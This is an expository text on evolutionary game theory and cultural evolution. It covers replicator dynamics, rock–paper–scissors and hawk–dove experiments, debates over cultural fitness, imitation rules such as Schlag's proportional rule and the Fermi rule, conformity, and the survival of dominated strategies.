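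The classification does not settle stability in games where the lead is positive in some directions and negative in others. In Zeeman's game, the lead equals 8d₂² − 5d₁², where d₁ and d₂ are the distances of the first two shares from one third, and the rest point is asymptotically stable. Chen and colleagues also give a game with rows 0, 3, −1; 3, 0, −1; and 1, 1, 0, in which the rest point is a saddle that attracts populations from some directions and repels them in others. They label its matrix negative semi-definite, but it has one positive and one negative eigenvalue, so it belongs to the same class as Zeeman's. B alone therefore cannot determine stability in this class. Linearising the replicator equation can still test stability near the rest point, but it does not show where paths far from that point go.

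### Laboratory tests

Experiments can separate the two approaches by changing the predicted dynamics without changing the Nash equilibrium. *Separating the Hawks from the Doves* (Oprea, Henwood and Friedman, 2011) did this with a hawk–dove game played continuously for 120 seconds at a time. In a single population, play converged closely to the mixed equilibrium. The same people then played the same game in two populations, each meeting only members of the other. In that setting, only strict equilibria are asymptotically stable. If slightly more than half of one population are hawks, doves do better in the other, and as doves spread there, hawks do better in the first. Play moved clearly towards hawks in one population and doves in the other.

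In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) ran 11 sessions with groups of eight students, who played against the group's average choice in 180-second periods. Each student clicked on a triangle to choose a pure strategy or a mixture, and its colours showed what every choice would currently earn. All the games had the same equilibrium of 25 per cent rock, 25 per cent paper and 50 per cent scissors, with a payoff of 48. In the stable game, wins earned 60, 60 or 30 more than a tie, and losses earned 12, 12 or 6 less. Two unstable games swapped the sizes of these gains and losses, and one of them also reversed which strategy beat which.

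The dynamics make different predictions for the unstable games. Under the replicator equation, the population spirals out to the boundary. If people who reconsider always switch to the current best strategy, it instead settles on a triangular loop inside the simplex, the Shapley triangle. The average over that loop differs from the Nash equilibrium:

| | rock | paper | scissors | average payoff |
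|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | 25% | 25% | 50% | 48 |
| average over the Shapley triangle | 24.2% | 31% | 44.9% | 51.1 |
| unstable game, instant changes | 24.7% | 31.8% | 43.5% | 49.8 |
| unstable game, slow changes | 22.8% | 28.1% | 49.1% | 49.1 |
| stable game, instant changes | 22.6% | 26.9% | 50.4% | 47.6 |

(The rows for the unstable game show the version with the usual order of wins. "Slow" means that a player's mixture took ten seconds to travel from one corner to another.)

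When players could adjust continuously, the groups cycled, and they cycled in the opposite direction in the game with the reversed order. The cycles were larger in the unstable games, but always smaller than the Shapley triangle and therefore much smaller than the replicator equation predicts. Cycles also persisted in the stable game, contrary to the predictions of both dynamics. They usually shrank over the five periods of a block, but groups remained about 0.1 away from equilibrium.

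Cason and colleagues' explanation is that people respond imprecisely and too many of them adjust at once. In their simulations, with fairly imprecise responses, the stable game settles only if each step covers less than about 30 per cent of the way to the target. They developed this explanation after seeing the data, so the experiment doesn't test it.

Hoffman, Suetens and colleagues (2015), in *An experimental investigation of evolutionary dynamics in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, used more people and a simpler design. They put 360 students into groups of 12. In each of 100 rounds, every student played one strategy against the other 11. The payoff was 0 for a loss, 1 for a tie and 1.1, 2 or 4 for a win, which corresponds to a win worth 0.1, 1 or 3 in the game above. They measured how many of the 12 would have to switch strategies to split the group evenly among the three. If students chose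 independently at random, the average would be 1.9, and 95 per cent of sessions would fall between 1.70 and 2.11.

With the smallest prize, 9 of 10 sessions lay above this range. With the two larger prizes, 19 of 20 lay inside it and one lay below. The Nash equilibrium is the same in all three games, so it predicts no difference between them. The result also held for the last 50 rounds alone, which makes it unlikely that the groups just needed more time. But the experiment found no difference between prizes of 2 and 4, although the replicator equation gives loops for 2 and an inward spiral for 4. With 12 people choosing separately, chance alone keeps a group almost two switches from an even split, so a weak pull towards the centre is hard to detect.

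Hoffman and colleagues also looked at individual choices. In half of the groups, players learned only their own payoff and the group's average after each round. These players were 14 percentage points more likely to repeat a strategy that had earned above the average than one that had earned below it. That is close to what the replicator equation assumes, although the players were adjusting their own behaviour without knowing anyone else's choices.

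Cycles can occur in discrete as well as continuous time. Wang, Xu and Zhou (2014), in *Social cycling and conditional responses in the Rock-Paper-Scissors game*, observed persistent cycles in groups whose members played in rounds against randomly chosen partners, although Cason and colleagues found no significant rotation in the stable game with play in rounds.

Later work has tried to control stability directly. In *Human game experiment to verify the equilibrium selection controlled by design* (Wang, Shan and colleagues, 2024), 30 students in groups of five played a five-strategy game in 40 sessions of 360 rounds. One equilibrium mixes three strategies that beat each other in a circle, and the other mixes the remaining two. After every round, a computer added rewards and taxes designed to change the stability of the first equilibrium without moving it. In the three settings that kept it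 stable, play stayed near it and cycled. In the two that made it unstable, play moved to the other equilibrium and the cycles vanished, as the replicator equation predicts. The evidence is a visual comparison of graphs, without statistical tests, and groups of five cannot divide equally among three strategies.

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Eigenmanifold in Game*, reanalysed six experimental treatments in which people chose prices or positions from a continuous range. They divided the range into 10 to 100 intervals, treated each as a strategy and linearised the replicator equation at the Nash equilibrium. In one treatment, prices fell in small steps and then jumped back up, mostly in the lower part of the range. In another, they rose gradually in the higher part and then dropped. The linearised equation correctly predicted the direction and location of both cycles. The predicted patterns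 were statistically significant at every level of detail, but that shows only that they explain some of the movement. Earlier work found no significant difference between the patterns that different dynamics produce, so the match supports evolutionary dynamics in general rather than the replicator equation in particular.

Bacteria provide a harder test because the experimenter cannot set the payoffs. In one system of three *E. coli* strains, one makes a toxin, one is resistant to it and one is sensitive. The toxin kills the sensitive strain, which outgrows the resistant one, which in turn outgrows the toxin producer. Kuhn, Junier and colleagues (2023), in *Nutrients and flow shape the cyclic dominance games between Escherichia coli strains*, tracked such strains in small 3D-printed bioreactors with different nutrients and flow rates. The strains met the requirements for cyclic dominance,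 but they showed no clear cycles or long-term coexistence. Knowing which strain beats which is therefore not enough to predict cycles or coexistence. In the simple game, the same circular ranking leads to coexistence when a win is worth 2 and to the boundary when it is worth 0.55.

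## What cultural fitness means

In the models so far, a strategy's payoff has also been its growth rate, but for learned traits the two can differ. A learned trait's growth rate is called its cultural fitness, which is the average rate at which each person who has the trait passes it on to someone new. If 100 people in a town know a card game and teach it to five others in a month, the game's cultural fitness is 0.05 per month.

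Write wᵢ for the cultural fitness of trait i and w̄ for the population's average. If people give up every trait at the same rate, the shares follow

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (wᵢ − w̄).

This equation has the form of the replicator equation, but it contains no payoffs. The payoffs of a game affect the outcome only if wᵢ depends on fᵢ, and how people learn determines whether it does.

A trait's cultural fitness is how well it spreads from person to person, which can differ from how much its bearers earn. A fisher who keeps a good spot secret earns well, but nobody learns the spot from him. A joke can spread across a country in a week even though its tellers earn almost nothing from it. Cultural fitness also differs from the number of children a trait's bearers have, since a celibate priest can teach hundreds of people. A trait can spread even if it harms its bearers, as smoking has.

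The first formal models date from the 1970s, when the geneticist Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and the mathematical biologist Marcus Feldman borrowed methods from population genetics and epidemiology (Nichols, Charbonneau and colleagues, *Cultural evolution*, 2024). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) traces the present research tradition to their work, including a 1981 book, and to a 1985 book by Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson. The two pairs use different terms. According to Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman define cultural fitness as a capacity for replication and call the preferential adoption of some traits "cultural selection". Richerson and Boyd call this "biased transmission" and keep "natural selection" for the effects of holding a trait, such as dying early. In their terms, biased transmission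 can spread smoking while natural selection acts against it.

### From earning more to spreading

The step from "this strategy earns more" to "this strategy spreads" needs four premises when people learn their strategies:

1. Others can see who does well.
2. People prefer to learn from those who do well.
3. What they pick up is the strategy that produced the success.
4. They reproduce it accurately.

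The anthropologists Henrich and Boyd (2002), in *On Modeling Cognition and Culture*, give a formula, based on the Price equation, that has a place for each premise. For a trait that a person either has or lacks, it becomes

change in x per round = ρ λ x(1 − x) + average copying error.

Here λ is the extra payoff that the trait brings, and ρ is how much each additional unit of payoff raises a person's chance of being the one others learn from. With two strategies, λ is f₁ − f₂, so without copying errors the formula is the replicator equation at a speed set by ρ. (Whether ρ stays constant depends on the copying rule, which the next section takes up.)

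If incomes are secret, ρ is zero. Learners then choose whom to imitate without regard to payoff, and the trait's share changes by chance, much as gene frequencies do without selection. If people resent the rich and avoid imitating them, ρ is negative and the strategy with the higher payoff becomes less common.

The third premise fails when learners copy a trait that accompanies success but does not cause it. Suppose skilled hunters earn 5 more than unskilled ones, and smoking lowers anyone's earnings by 1. Seventy per cent of smokers are skilled, against 45 per cent of non-smokers. Compared with an unskilled non-smoker, smokers earn on average 0.7 × 5 − 1 = 2.5 more and non-smokers 0.45 × 5 = 2.25 more. Smokers therefore attract more learners per person and pass on their habit, although every smoker would earn more by quitting.

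Ramsey and De Block compare this to genetic hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because of the other genes its bearers carry. The spread doesn't last if only success attracts learners. Smoking is easier to pick up than hunting skill, so unskilled people take up the habit too. Once the share of skilled hunters among smokers exceeds the share among non-smokers by less than 20 percentage points, smokers earn less than non-smokers and the habit declines. Admired people can keep a harmful habit going for longer, because they may attract learners without earning more.

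### A custom that lowers fertility

Suppose families with a custom of marrying late only replace themselves, while the rest of the population grows by 1 per cent a year. Children at first adopt their parents' custom. If nothing else happened, the custom's share of the population would shrink towards zero.

Now let people also learn from neighbours. Each year, every 100 people with the custom win over 3 others when the custom is rare, and proportionally fewer as the pool of possible converts shrinks. The share of the custom then changes at the rate

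dx/dt = (0.03 − 0.01) x(1 − x),

so the custom spreads because learning adds more than low fertility takes away. It goes from 10 to 90 per cent of the population in about 220 years, while the population's growth falls from 0.9 to 0.1 per cent a year. If every 100 bearers won over fewer than one person a year, the custom would die out.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, learning from peers allows traits to spread even when they reduce the biological fitness of their bearers. When children learn only from their parents, however, a custom that halves the number of children also halves the number of learners.

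In *Modelling cultural selection on biological fitness*, Micheletti (2020) distinguishes Cultural Selection 1, in which a learned trait spreads because of its effect on biological fitness, from Cultural Selection 2, in which it spreads because of its cultural fitness. The late-marriage custom declines under the first process and spreads under the second. Micheletti argues that confusing the two makes it hard to connect studies of how behaviour affects survival and reproduction with studies of how people learn it.

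Claire El Mouden and colleagues formalised the distinction in 2014, also using the Price equation. Selection among cultural traits increases cultural fitness, which can differ from genetic fitness. When they differ, genetic selection favours minds that resist traits that leave their bearers with fewer descendants. In the late-marriage example, the custom takes over in only about eight generations, which leaves little time for such resistance to evolve.

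### Is cultural fitness well defined?

Some critics think the notion of cultural fitness is empty. The biologist David Sloan Wilson pointed out that if the opening of Beethoven's Fifth counts as a powerful idea only because it is common, "we have achieved no insight". This objection applies to cultural fitness as a bare growth rate, because saying that a strategy spread because its fitness was high only repeats that it spread. The claim that a strategy spreads because it earns more avoids the objection, since one can measure earnings without looking at who copies whom, and the claim can turn out to be false.

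Gabora (2011), in *Five clarifications about cultural evolution*, also objects that there is no objective basis for determining cultural fitness. Biologists count an organism's offspring in the next generation, but an idea that seemed dead can come back into fashion, so culture has no clear generations. Ramsey and De Block answer that one can count over an interval of time instead, as biologists often do for species that reproduce repeatedly. The continuous-time replicator equation has no generations either, so the lack of clear generations in culture is not a problem for it.

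It is also unclear what to count. Ramsey and De Block imagine a designer who draws a T-shirt, scans the drawing and saves two copies. The factory makes a large number of shirts and sells 5 per cent of them. Then a group of people each buy twenty. One could measure the design's fitness by counting files, shirts made, shirts sold or buyers. Ramsey and De Block propose counting people, each only once per trait, just as botanists compare purple and white foxgloves by counting plants rather than flowers. This fits the population state, which consists of shares of people. However, a table-tennis player who uses two grips would be counted under both, so the shares would add up to more than 1 unless one treats "uses both" as a separate strategy.

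Pontus Strimling, Magnus Enquist and Kimmo Eriksson raise the hardest objections. People keep their genes for life but can forget or replace habits. A cultural trait's success therefore depends on how easily people adopt it and how long they keep it, and the relative importance of the two depends on how often people get a chance to learn.

For example, suppose half of all adults have a catchy habit and half a sticky one. A child with neither habit adopts the catchy one with probability 0.9 on meeting an adult who has it, and the sticky one with probability 0.3. A child with the catchy habit switches to the sticky one with probability 0.15 at each later meeting with an adult who has it, and nobody switches back. After one meeting, children with the catchy habit outnumber those with the sticky one three to one. After seven meetings the two habits are about equally common, and after twenty the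 sticky one is ahead by more than four to one, so the ranking of the two habits depends on the number of meetings.

Ramsey and De Block accept this and conclude that cultural fitness must include retention. They find that several standard works define it by the chance of imitation alone, and such definitions give poor predictions. Subtracting from wᵢ the rate at which people give up trait i brings retention into the equation for the shares.

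Strimling and colleagues treat two traits as equally fit if they can coexist in a stable balance. They construct a case in which trait 1 is as fit as trait 2 and as fit as trait 3, yet trait 3 is fitter than trait 2. If each trait's fitness were a single number, traits 2 and 3 would have to be equally fit. Strimling and colleagues conclude that when learning opportunities are few, a general index of success may be logically impossible and cultural fitness meaningless.

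Ramsey and De Block reply with an example of three versions of a joke. One is hard to learn but so funny that nobody forgets it, and it can coexist with either of the other two, which are moderately funny. Of those two, the one that is easier to learn drives out the other. They don't find this strange, because biological fitness behaves the same way. Among side-blotched lizards, orange-throated males beat blue-throated ones, blue beat yellow, and yellow beat orange. A fitness comparison holds only for a given set of competitors and conditions.

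The reply succeeds, but it makes cultural fitness a function of the population state, as payoffs are in rock–paper–scissors, and of circumstances such as how often people learn. Fitness therefore cannot be a fixed score that belongs to an idea, as many people want it to be. The replicator equation needs only a fitness function of this kind, provided one can specify it.

According to *Hanging on to the Edges*, journals of sociology, politics and history contain few empirical calculations of cultural fitness. Definitions also vary. The modelling paper *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) counts an agent's descendants over an interval of time, but notes that many definitions conflict and that one could use wealth instead. In *Efficiency fosters cumulative culture across species*, cultural fitness means how learnable a behaviour is.

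### Are ideas replicators?

The fourth premise, accurate copying, has drawn the most criticism. The anthropologists Dan Sperber, Scott Atran and Pascal Boyer argue that ideas do not replicate. Learners cannot see into other people's minds, so they watch what others do or say and infer the idea behind it. The result is usually inaccurate, varies continuously instead of coming in separate types, and drifts towards forms that human minds find natural, which Sperber calls attractors. If this is right, it seems that selection among ideas can have little effect, since every act of learning alters what selection has favoured.

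Nichols and colleagues report that most researchers in the field now agree that cultural transmission is not replication. They also note that it is hard to say what counts as an accurate copy. If Andrew sings a line and Tim repeats it in another key with different words, it is unclear whether Tim has copied him. A game helps because it specifies which differences matter. In the public goods game, two people use the same strategy if both contribute, whatever their reasons.

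Henrich and Boyd accept the critics' premises for the sake of argument and use three models to show that the conclusions do not follow. One model deals with inaccurate copying. Suppose people hold either belief A or belief B, and learners misread one person in five. If 80 per cent of people hold A and every learner copies one person, 68 per cent hold A after one round and 52 per cent after five, so the tradition is soon lost. But if each learner observes ten people and adopts the belief that seems most common among them, most of the errors cancel out. The share holding A then rises from 80 to about 87 per cent after one round, and in a population where everybody holds A, only about 2 per cent of learners end up with B.

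This conformity preserves traditions and gives an advantage to whatever is common, so two populations with identical payoffs can keep different beliefs. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a belief still spreads if its holders are twice as successful, but they concede that a weak advantage would not be enough.

Another of their models has no copies at all. Everyone tries to learn a skill from the most skilled person in a group of N, and the typical learner falls short by an amount α. Results vary around that level, with a spread of β, and a few learners surpass their model by luck. The average skill rises if

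N > e^(α/β − 0.577).

If α is five times β, the skill improves only in groups of more than 83 people, so it decays with 50 learners and improves with 200. Errors that differ from person to person help, because a few of them are improvements. The model shows that culture can become better adapted without replication, but it doesn't support the replicator equation, because no two people in it share a strategy.

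Their remaining model bears directly on that equation. Each person's belief is a number x between 0 and 1. In one example, 0 is the belief that the Moon has a mind with moods and goals, and 1 is the belief that it is a rock. A number in between could mean believing that gravity moves the Moon but its colour shows its mood. In each round, everyone observes another person and infers that person's belief. The inference is pulled towards the lower attractor if the observed belief is below a dividing line m, and towards the upper attractor if it is above. People with higher numbers are slightly more likely to have learners, with a chance proportional to 1 + sx, where s is much smaller than the pull.

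In the simulation, 200 people start with beliefs spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line m is at 0.6, s is 0.05, and each inference covers half the remaining distance to the attractor. After ten rounds, that distance has shrunk to about a thousandth of what it was. The beliefs, which began as a continuous range, now fall into two clusters. From then on, the share x of people in the upper cluster changes by

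s x(1 − x) / (1 + s x)

per round, which is the replicator equation in discrete time with payoffs of s and 0. The upper cluster grows from 40 to 95 per cent in about 70 rounds. Strong attractors therefore create the separate types that the replicator equation requires, and the weak preference decides which type wins. The argument needs at least two attractors, since with only one there would be nothing to select.

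Claidière and Sperber (2007), in *The role of attraction in cultural evolution*, object that this result depends on treating attraction as deterministic. In Henrich and Boyd's model, a learner who observes someone above the line never ends up below it. Claidière and Sperber argue that if attraction is probabilistic, both attraction and selection affect the final outcome.

A small addition to the model shows why. Suppose 3 per cent of those who observe someone in the upper cluster end up in the lower one, and 1 per cent cross in the other direction. These crossings alone would bring the upper cluster to 25 per cent of the population, and selection alone would bring it to 100 per cent. With both, it settles at 54 per cent. If the crossings are ten times rarer, it settles at 94 per cent, close to Henrich and Boyd's answer. The equation with mutation, in which some children do not use their parent's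 strategy, describes all these cases.

Which side is right then depends on how often learners cross between attractors compared with how strongly they prefer to copy some people over others, and both may vary with the kind of belief. Some evidence favours attraction. *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* cites laboratory experiments in which culture acquires many of its non-random features without selection. Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber therefore propose treating selection as a special form of attraction. On that view the replicator equation is still correct where it applies, but it applies only when people mostly end up with the strategy they observed.

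## Copying the successful

Payoffs affect a learned trait only through how people choose whom to imitate. Success-biased copying means preferring to learn from people who visibly earn more or perform better, and one simple version of it leads exactly to the replicator equation.

Suppose each person in a large, well-mixed population meets one random other person per unit of time and compares payoffs. If the other person earned more, the first person adopts their strategy with probability σ times the payoff difference, where the constant σ is small enough to keep this probability below 1. Otherwise, the first person keeps their current strategy.

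Take two strategies i and j, and suppose that i earns more. Users of j who meet a user of i make up a share xᵢxⱼ of the population, and a fraction σ(fᵢ − fⱼ) of them switch. If j earns more, the flow runs the other way and has the same size. In both cases the pair adds σxᵢxⱼ(fᵢ − fⱼ) to the rate of change of xᵢ. Summing over all strategies j gives

dxᵢ/dt = σ xᵢ Σⱼ xⱼ (fᵢ − fⱼ) = σ xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄),

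because the shares xⱼ add up to 1 and Σⱼ xⱼfⱼ is the average payoff. This is the replicator equation at a speed set by σ. When hawks are 10 per cent of the population in the hawk–dove game, 9 per cent of the population are doves who meet a hawk, and the difference in expected payoff is 0.8, so the hawks' share rises at the rate 0.072σ. Nobody has to be born or die, as in the derivation from growth rates.

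Other rules have the same result. Mertikopoulos and Viossat (2022), in *Survival of dominated strategies under imitation dynamics*, list two that need less information. In one, people look only at the other person's payoff and switch at the rate K + fⱼ, where K is a constant that keeps the rate positive. In the other, they look only at their own payoff and switch at the rate K − fᵢ, so the dissatisfied switch most. With 10 per cent hawks, the rates per meeting are:

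| rule | a dove that meets a hawk switches at rate | a hawk that meets a dove switches at rate | difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| compare both payoffs | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| look at the other's payoff (K = 2) | 3.7 | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| look at one's own payoff (K = 3) | 2.1 | 1.3 | 0.8 |

Only the difference affects the shares. But under the last two rules, people keep switching back and forth even when all strategies earn the same.

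### One round is enough

Nobody can observe an expected payoff. People see what someone earned on a particular occasion, and a hawk that happened to meet another hawk looks like a failure even when hawks do well on average. Fontanari shows that this doesn't matter if the switching probability is proportional to the difference. With 10 per cent hawks, a meeting between a hawk and a dove who have each played one round looks like this:

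| the hawk earned | the dove earned | probability | who may switch | difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | the dove | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | the dove | 2 |
| −1 | 1 | 0.09 | the hawk | 2 |
| −1 | 0 | 0.01 | the hawk | 1 |

Weighted by these probabilities, the pull on doves is 0.81 + 0.18 = 0.99 and the pull on hawks is 0.18 + 0.01 = 0.19. The net pull is 0.8, the same as for expected payoffs, because the average of a difference equals the difference of the averages. Some hawks now mistakenly become doves, but additional doves become hawks and offset them.

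Fontanari's proof for groups uses the same steps, with more possible payoffs. Suppose half the population contributes in the threshold game where groups of five need three contributors. A contributor then earns 0.8 with probability 11/16 and −0.2 otherwise, and a non-contributor earns 1 with probability 5/16 and 0 otherwise. The pull towards contributing is 0.378 and the pull away from it is 0.203, so the net pull is 0.175, which equals the difference in expected payoffs. This equality requires that the two people who compare payoffs played in separate random groups.

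Earlier proofs assumed that people compare average payoffs over many games and sometimes copy someone who earned less. Fontanari's proof needs neither assumption, but it does need a very large population.

### Why this rule and not another

The rule is convenient for the mathematics, but the economist Karl Schlag also gave a reason for people to use it. *Why Imitate, and if so, How?* (Schlag 1994) considers a game between two types of people, such as buyers and sellers. In each round, everyone meets a random member of the other type, then sees the action and payoff of one other person of their own type. People remember only the last round and know nothing about the game except the lowest and highest payoffs it can give.

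Schlag calls a rule improving if it never lowers expected payoff from one round to the next, whatever the game and whatever everyone is currently doing. This expectation is calculated assuming that everyone else keeps their current action and that the individual is equally likely to be in the position of any person of their type.

Schlag proves that a rule is improving exactly when it meets two conditions. First, the person never switches to an action they have not just seen, since an unseen action might be the worst one. Second, when users of two different actions see each other, the difference between their probabilities of switching is proportional to the difference between their payoffs. As in Fontanari's proof, proportionality is necessary because each observed payoff is a single draw from an unknown distribution, and only a linear rule turns many such draws into a comparison of averages.

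"Best" means improving by the largest possible amount in every game and every state. The constant σ is then 1 divided by the range of possible payoffs. Several rules achieve this, but only one, switching in proportion to the payoff difference, never copies someone who earned less. It also involves the least switching. If people cannot see what others earn, the only best rule is to switch in proportion to one's own shortfall from the highest possible payoff. One can interpret this as setting a random target each round and copying someone whenever one misses it.

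The seemingly sensible rule "copy anyone who did better" fails the test. Schlag's example, with one payoff set to 6, is:

| | against B₁ | against B₂ |
|---|---|---|
| action 1 earns | 6 | 0 |
| action 2 earns | 2 | 1 |

If 40 per cent of the other type use B₁, action 1 earns 2.4 on average and action 2 earns 1.4. But a user of action 1 earns more than a user of action 2 in only 40 per cent of comparisons, so more people switch to action 2 than away from it. Starting from an even split between the two actions, copying anyone who did better lowers the average payoff by 0.05 in one round, while the proportional rule raises it by about 0.04.

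People can choose the worse action even when they know the game. Suppose they infer from the payoffs the moves of two people of the other type, and choose the best reply to those two moves. If 10 per cent of the other type use B₁, action 2 has the higher expected payoff, 1.1 against 0.6, but the 19 per cent of people who see at least one B₁ choose action 1.

Schlag's result is about a worst case. Someone with a longer memory or some idea of which games are likely can do better, and Schlag calls the rule a benchmark rather than an explanation of behaviour. If each person played against everyone before comparing payoffs, luck would no longer affect the comparison, and copying anyone who did better would be the preferred rule. People must also know the highest and lowest possible payoffs, since no useful improving rule exists for unbounded payoffs.

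The assumption that others keep their strategies matters most. In the prisoner's dilemma, anyone who switches to defection raises their own payoff, as long as nobody else switches. When everyone uses the rule, defection spreads and the average payoff falls.

Schlag shows that a large population of such people stays close to a discrete version of the replicator equation with high probability, but only over a fixed number of rounds. The argument also requires that people observe others in the same situation as themselves. *Dynamics of cooperation in concurrent games* (2025) notes that copying is less plausible when people interact with different partners, because a strategy that works for one person may not work for another.

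### When the response is not proportional

Many models use the Fermi rule, which takes its name from a formula in physics. A person who earned f₁ copies someone who earned f₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−β(f₂ − f₁))),

where β, the intensity of selection, measures how strongly people respond to payoffs. At β = 0 they toss a coin, and at very high β they almost always copy the better earner. In between, they sometimes copy someone who earned less.

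With two strategies and expected payoffs, the flows add up to

dx/dt = x(1 − x) tanh(β(f₁ − f₂)/2).

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, rises from −1 to 1 along an S-shaped curve and is nearly straight around zero. When β is small, the equation is therefore close to the replicator equation at speed β/2. *The fitness landscape of social norms in social dilemmas* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) also describes this limit, but puts each strategy's lead over the average inside the tanh. Adding up the flows does not give that formula, and the shares would no longer sum to 1 under it.

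With two strategies, the rest points and the direction of movement stay the same, and only the speed changes. This no longer holds when people compare the payoffs of a single round. In the stag hunt, a hare hunter always gets 3, while a stag hunter gets 4 with probability x and 0 otherwise. The replicator equation puts the threshold for stag hunting at 75 per cent, but under the Fermi rule it depends on β:

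| intensity β | stag hunting spreads above |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% |
| 1 | 66% |
| 5 | 50% |

Compared with a hare hunter, a stag hunter earns 3 less when the hunt fails and 1 more when it succeeds. The replicator equation gives the loss three times the weight of the gain, but a person who always copies the better earner gives them equal weight. Under this copying rule, stag hunting spreads when it succeeds more than half the time. At a 60 per cent success rate, stag hunters earn 2.4 on average against 3 for hare hunters, but they win most comparisons because their median payoff, 4, is higher than the hare hunters' fixed payoff.

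The median also decides when people can compare expected payoffs but always copy the better earner. A strategy then gains users from everyone who earns less and loses them to everyone who earns more, so

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (share of people who earn less − share of people who earn more).

A strategy grows if its payoff is above the population's median and shrinks if it is below. A strategy that earns exactly the median can grow or shrink. Suppose 20 per cent of people earn 10, 50 per cent earn 2 and 30 per cent earn 1. The average is 3.3, so the strategy that earns 2 shrinks under the replicator equation. It grows when people copy the successful, because more people earn less than 2 than earn more.

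### Conformity

People also copy what is common, whatever it pays. Molleman, Pen and Weissing (2013), in *Effects of Conformism on the Cultural Evolution of Social Behaviour*, ask what happens when a fraction γ of learning is conformist and the rest responds to payoffs. They first treat conformity as if it were a game in which a strategy's payoff is its population share multiplied by a constant s. With two strategies, A at share x and B, the advantage of A becomes

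(1 − γ)(f_A − f_B) + γs(2x − 1).

The second term is positive when A is in the majority and negative otherwise. Applied to three of the games used earlier, with s = 1, the formula gives:

| game | no conformity | 60% of learning is conformist |
|---|---|---|
| linear public goods game | contributors die out | contributors take over above 63%, otherwise die out |
| stag hunt | stag hunters take over above 75% | stag hunters take over above 64% |
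| hawk–dove | settles at 50% hawks | whichever type starts in the majority takes over |

In the public goods game, contributors earn 0.4 less than non-contributors, whatever share of the population contributes. Universal contribution still becomes stable once more than 29 per cent of learning is conformist. In the hawk–dove game, the mixed state stops being stable at 50 per cent conformist learning, and the population then becomes all doves or all hawks, depending on where it starts. Everyone earns 0.5 in the mixed state, 1 if all become doves and −1 if all become hawks.

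To check this shortcut, Molleman and colleagues also modelled groups of 30 in which people change one at a time, using one Fermi-type rule for payoffs and another for the number of people using each strategy. The results agreed with those from the shortcut. Conformity also made coexistence end sooner in games like hawk–dove.

They then asked whether conformity helps cooperation to spread. Some researchers argue that it does, because it makes people alike within groups and different between groups, so that successful groups can serve as models. The simulated population had 1,000 people in 10 to 200 groups and started with a single cooperator. Within groups, defectors earned more, but people in cooperative groups earned more than people in groups of defectors. Occasionally someone compared payoffs with a member of another group and might copy that person.

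Cooperation took over more often when more of the learning was conformist. Molleman and colleagues argue that this is misleading, because conformist learning displaces payoff-based learning, and payoff-based learning works against cooperators within a group. They therefore compared conformist learning with an equal amount of random copying. Conformity made cooperation less likely to take over than random copying did, for every combination of settings they tried. A cooperator who appears in a group of defectors is in the minority and earns less than the others, so conformist and payoff-based learning both push towards defection.

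The result depends on cooperation spreading from person to person. Molleman and colleagues cite another simulation study where conformity does help when entire groups replace other groups. They also assume that everybody mixes the two kinds of learning in the same proportions. If some people were pure conformists and others looked only at payoffs, a hawk–dove population could stay mixed, with the conformists all playing the common strategy and the others choosing the rare one.

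### Exploration and small populations

Copying cannot bring back a strategy that nobody uses. People also try things for no visible reason, and one can add this to the equation. If each person picks one of the n strategies at random at the rate μ, then

dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) + μ(1/n − xᵢ).

In the linear public goods game, contributors then survive at about 2 per cent of the population when μ is 0.02 and at 11 per cent when it is 0.1. Exploration happens at the same rate whatever everyone earns, unlike mutation at birth, so adding a constant to all payoffs still changes nothing. Multiplying the payoffs does matter, because it speeds up copying but not exploration.

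In a small population, chance can carry a strategy to victory even though it earns less. Take the linear public goods game in a population of 30 that uses the Fermi rule, with one contributor at the start. Contributors earn about 0.48 less than others here, because they cannot benefit from meeting themselves. Losing a contributor is therefore always r = e^(0.48β) times as likely as gaining one, and the lone contributor's strategy takes over with probability

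(r − 1) / (r³⁰ − 1).

At β = 0.1, a lone contributor among non-contributors has a 1.5 per cent chance of taking over, compared with 3.3 per cent if people copied at random. A lone non-contributor among contributors has only about a 6 per cent chance, although under the replicator equation it is certain to take over. At β = 1, the contributor's chance falls to about three in ten million. Without exploration, everyone in such a population eventually uses the same strategy, even in hawk–dove, although that can take a long time.

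### How dominated strategies survive

A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, or some fixed mixture of others, earns more in every population state. Such strategies die out under the replicator equation. A strategy dominated by a single other strategy also dies out under any rule that ranks growth rates in the same order as payoffs.

Mixtures make this harder. Suppose people are drawn to a strategy in proportion to some increasing function g of its payoff, so that g(fᵢ) replaces fᵢ in the replicator equation. Viossat (2011), in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, gives a small game that shows what can go wrong. With numbers filled in, it is:

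| | when opponents play L | when opponents play R |
|---|---|---|
| strategy T earns | 1 | 9 |
| strategy M earns | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| strategy B earns | 9 | 1 |

Choosing T or B by tossing a coin earns 5 on average whatever the opponent plays, so it dominates M. Suppose opponents play L and R half the time each, and g is the square root, so that each additional unit of payoff impresses people less than the one before. T and B then grow at an average rate of (1 + 3)/2 = 2, while M grows at about 2.2. M takes over because people are drawn to its steady payoff, even though it earns less on average.

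Hofbauer and Weibull (1996), in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies*, proved that all dominated pure strategies die out if the growth rates satisfy a condition called convex monotonicity. For a rule with a function g, this means that g rises at a constant or increasing rate. If g does not, a dominated pure strategy survives in some game. Viossat showed that if g rises at an increasing rate, a mixture dominated by a single strategy can survive. Only a linear g, which gives the replicator equation, therefore eliminates every kind of dominated strategy.

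The replicator equation in discrete time also fails this test, even though payoffs enter it linearly. Population sizes multiply from one generation to the next, so a strategy's long-run growth depends on the average logarithm of its payoff. If the payoffs in the table are numbers of offspring, the populations playing T and B grow by a factor of √(1 × 9) = 3 per generation on average, and the population playing M grows by a factor of 4.9.

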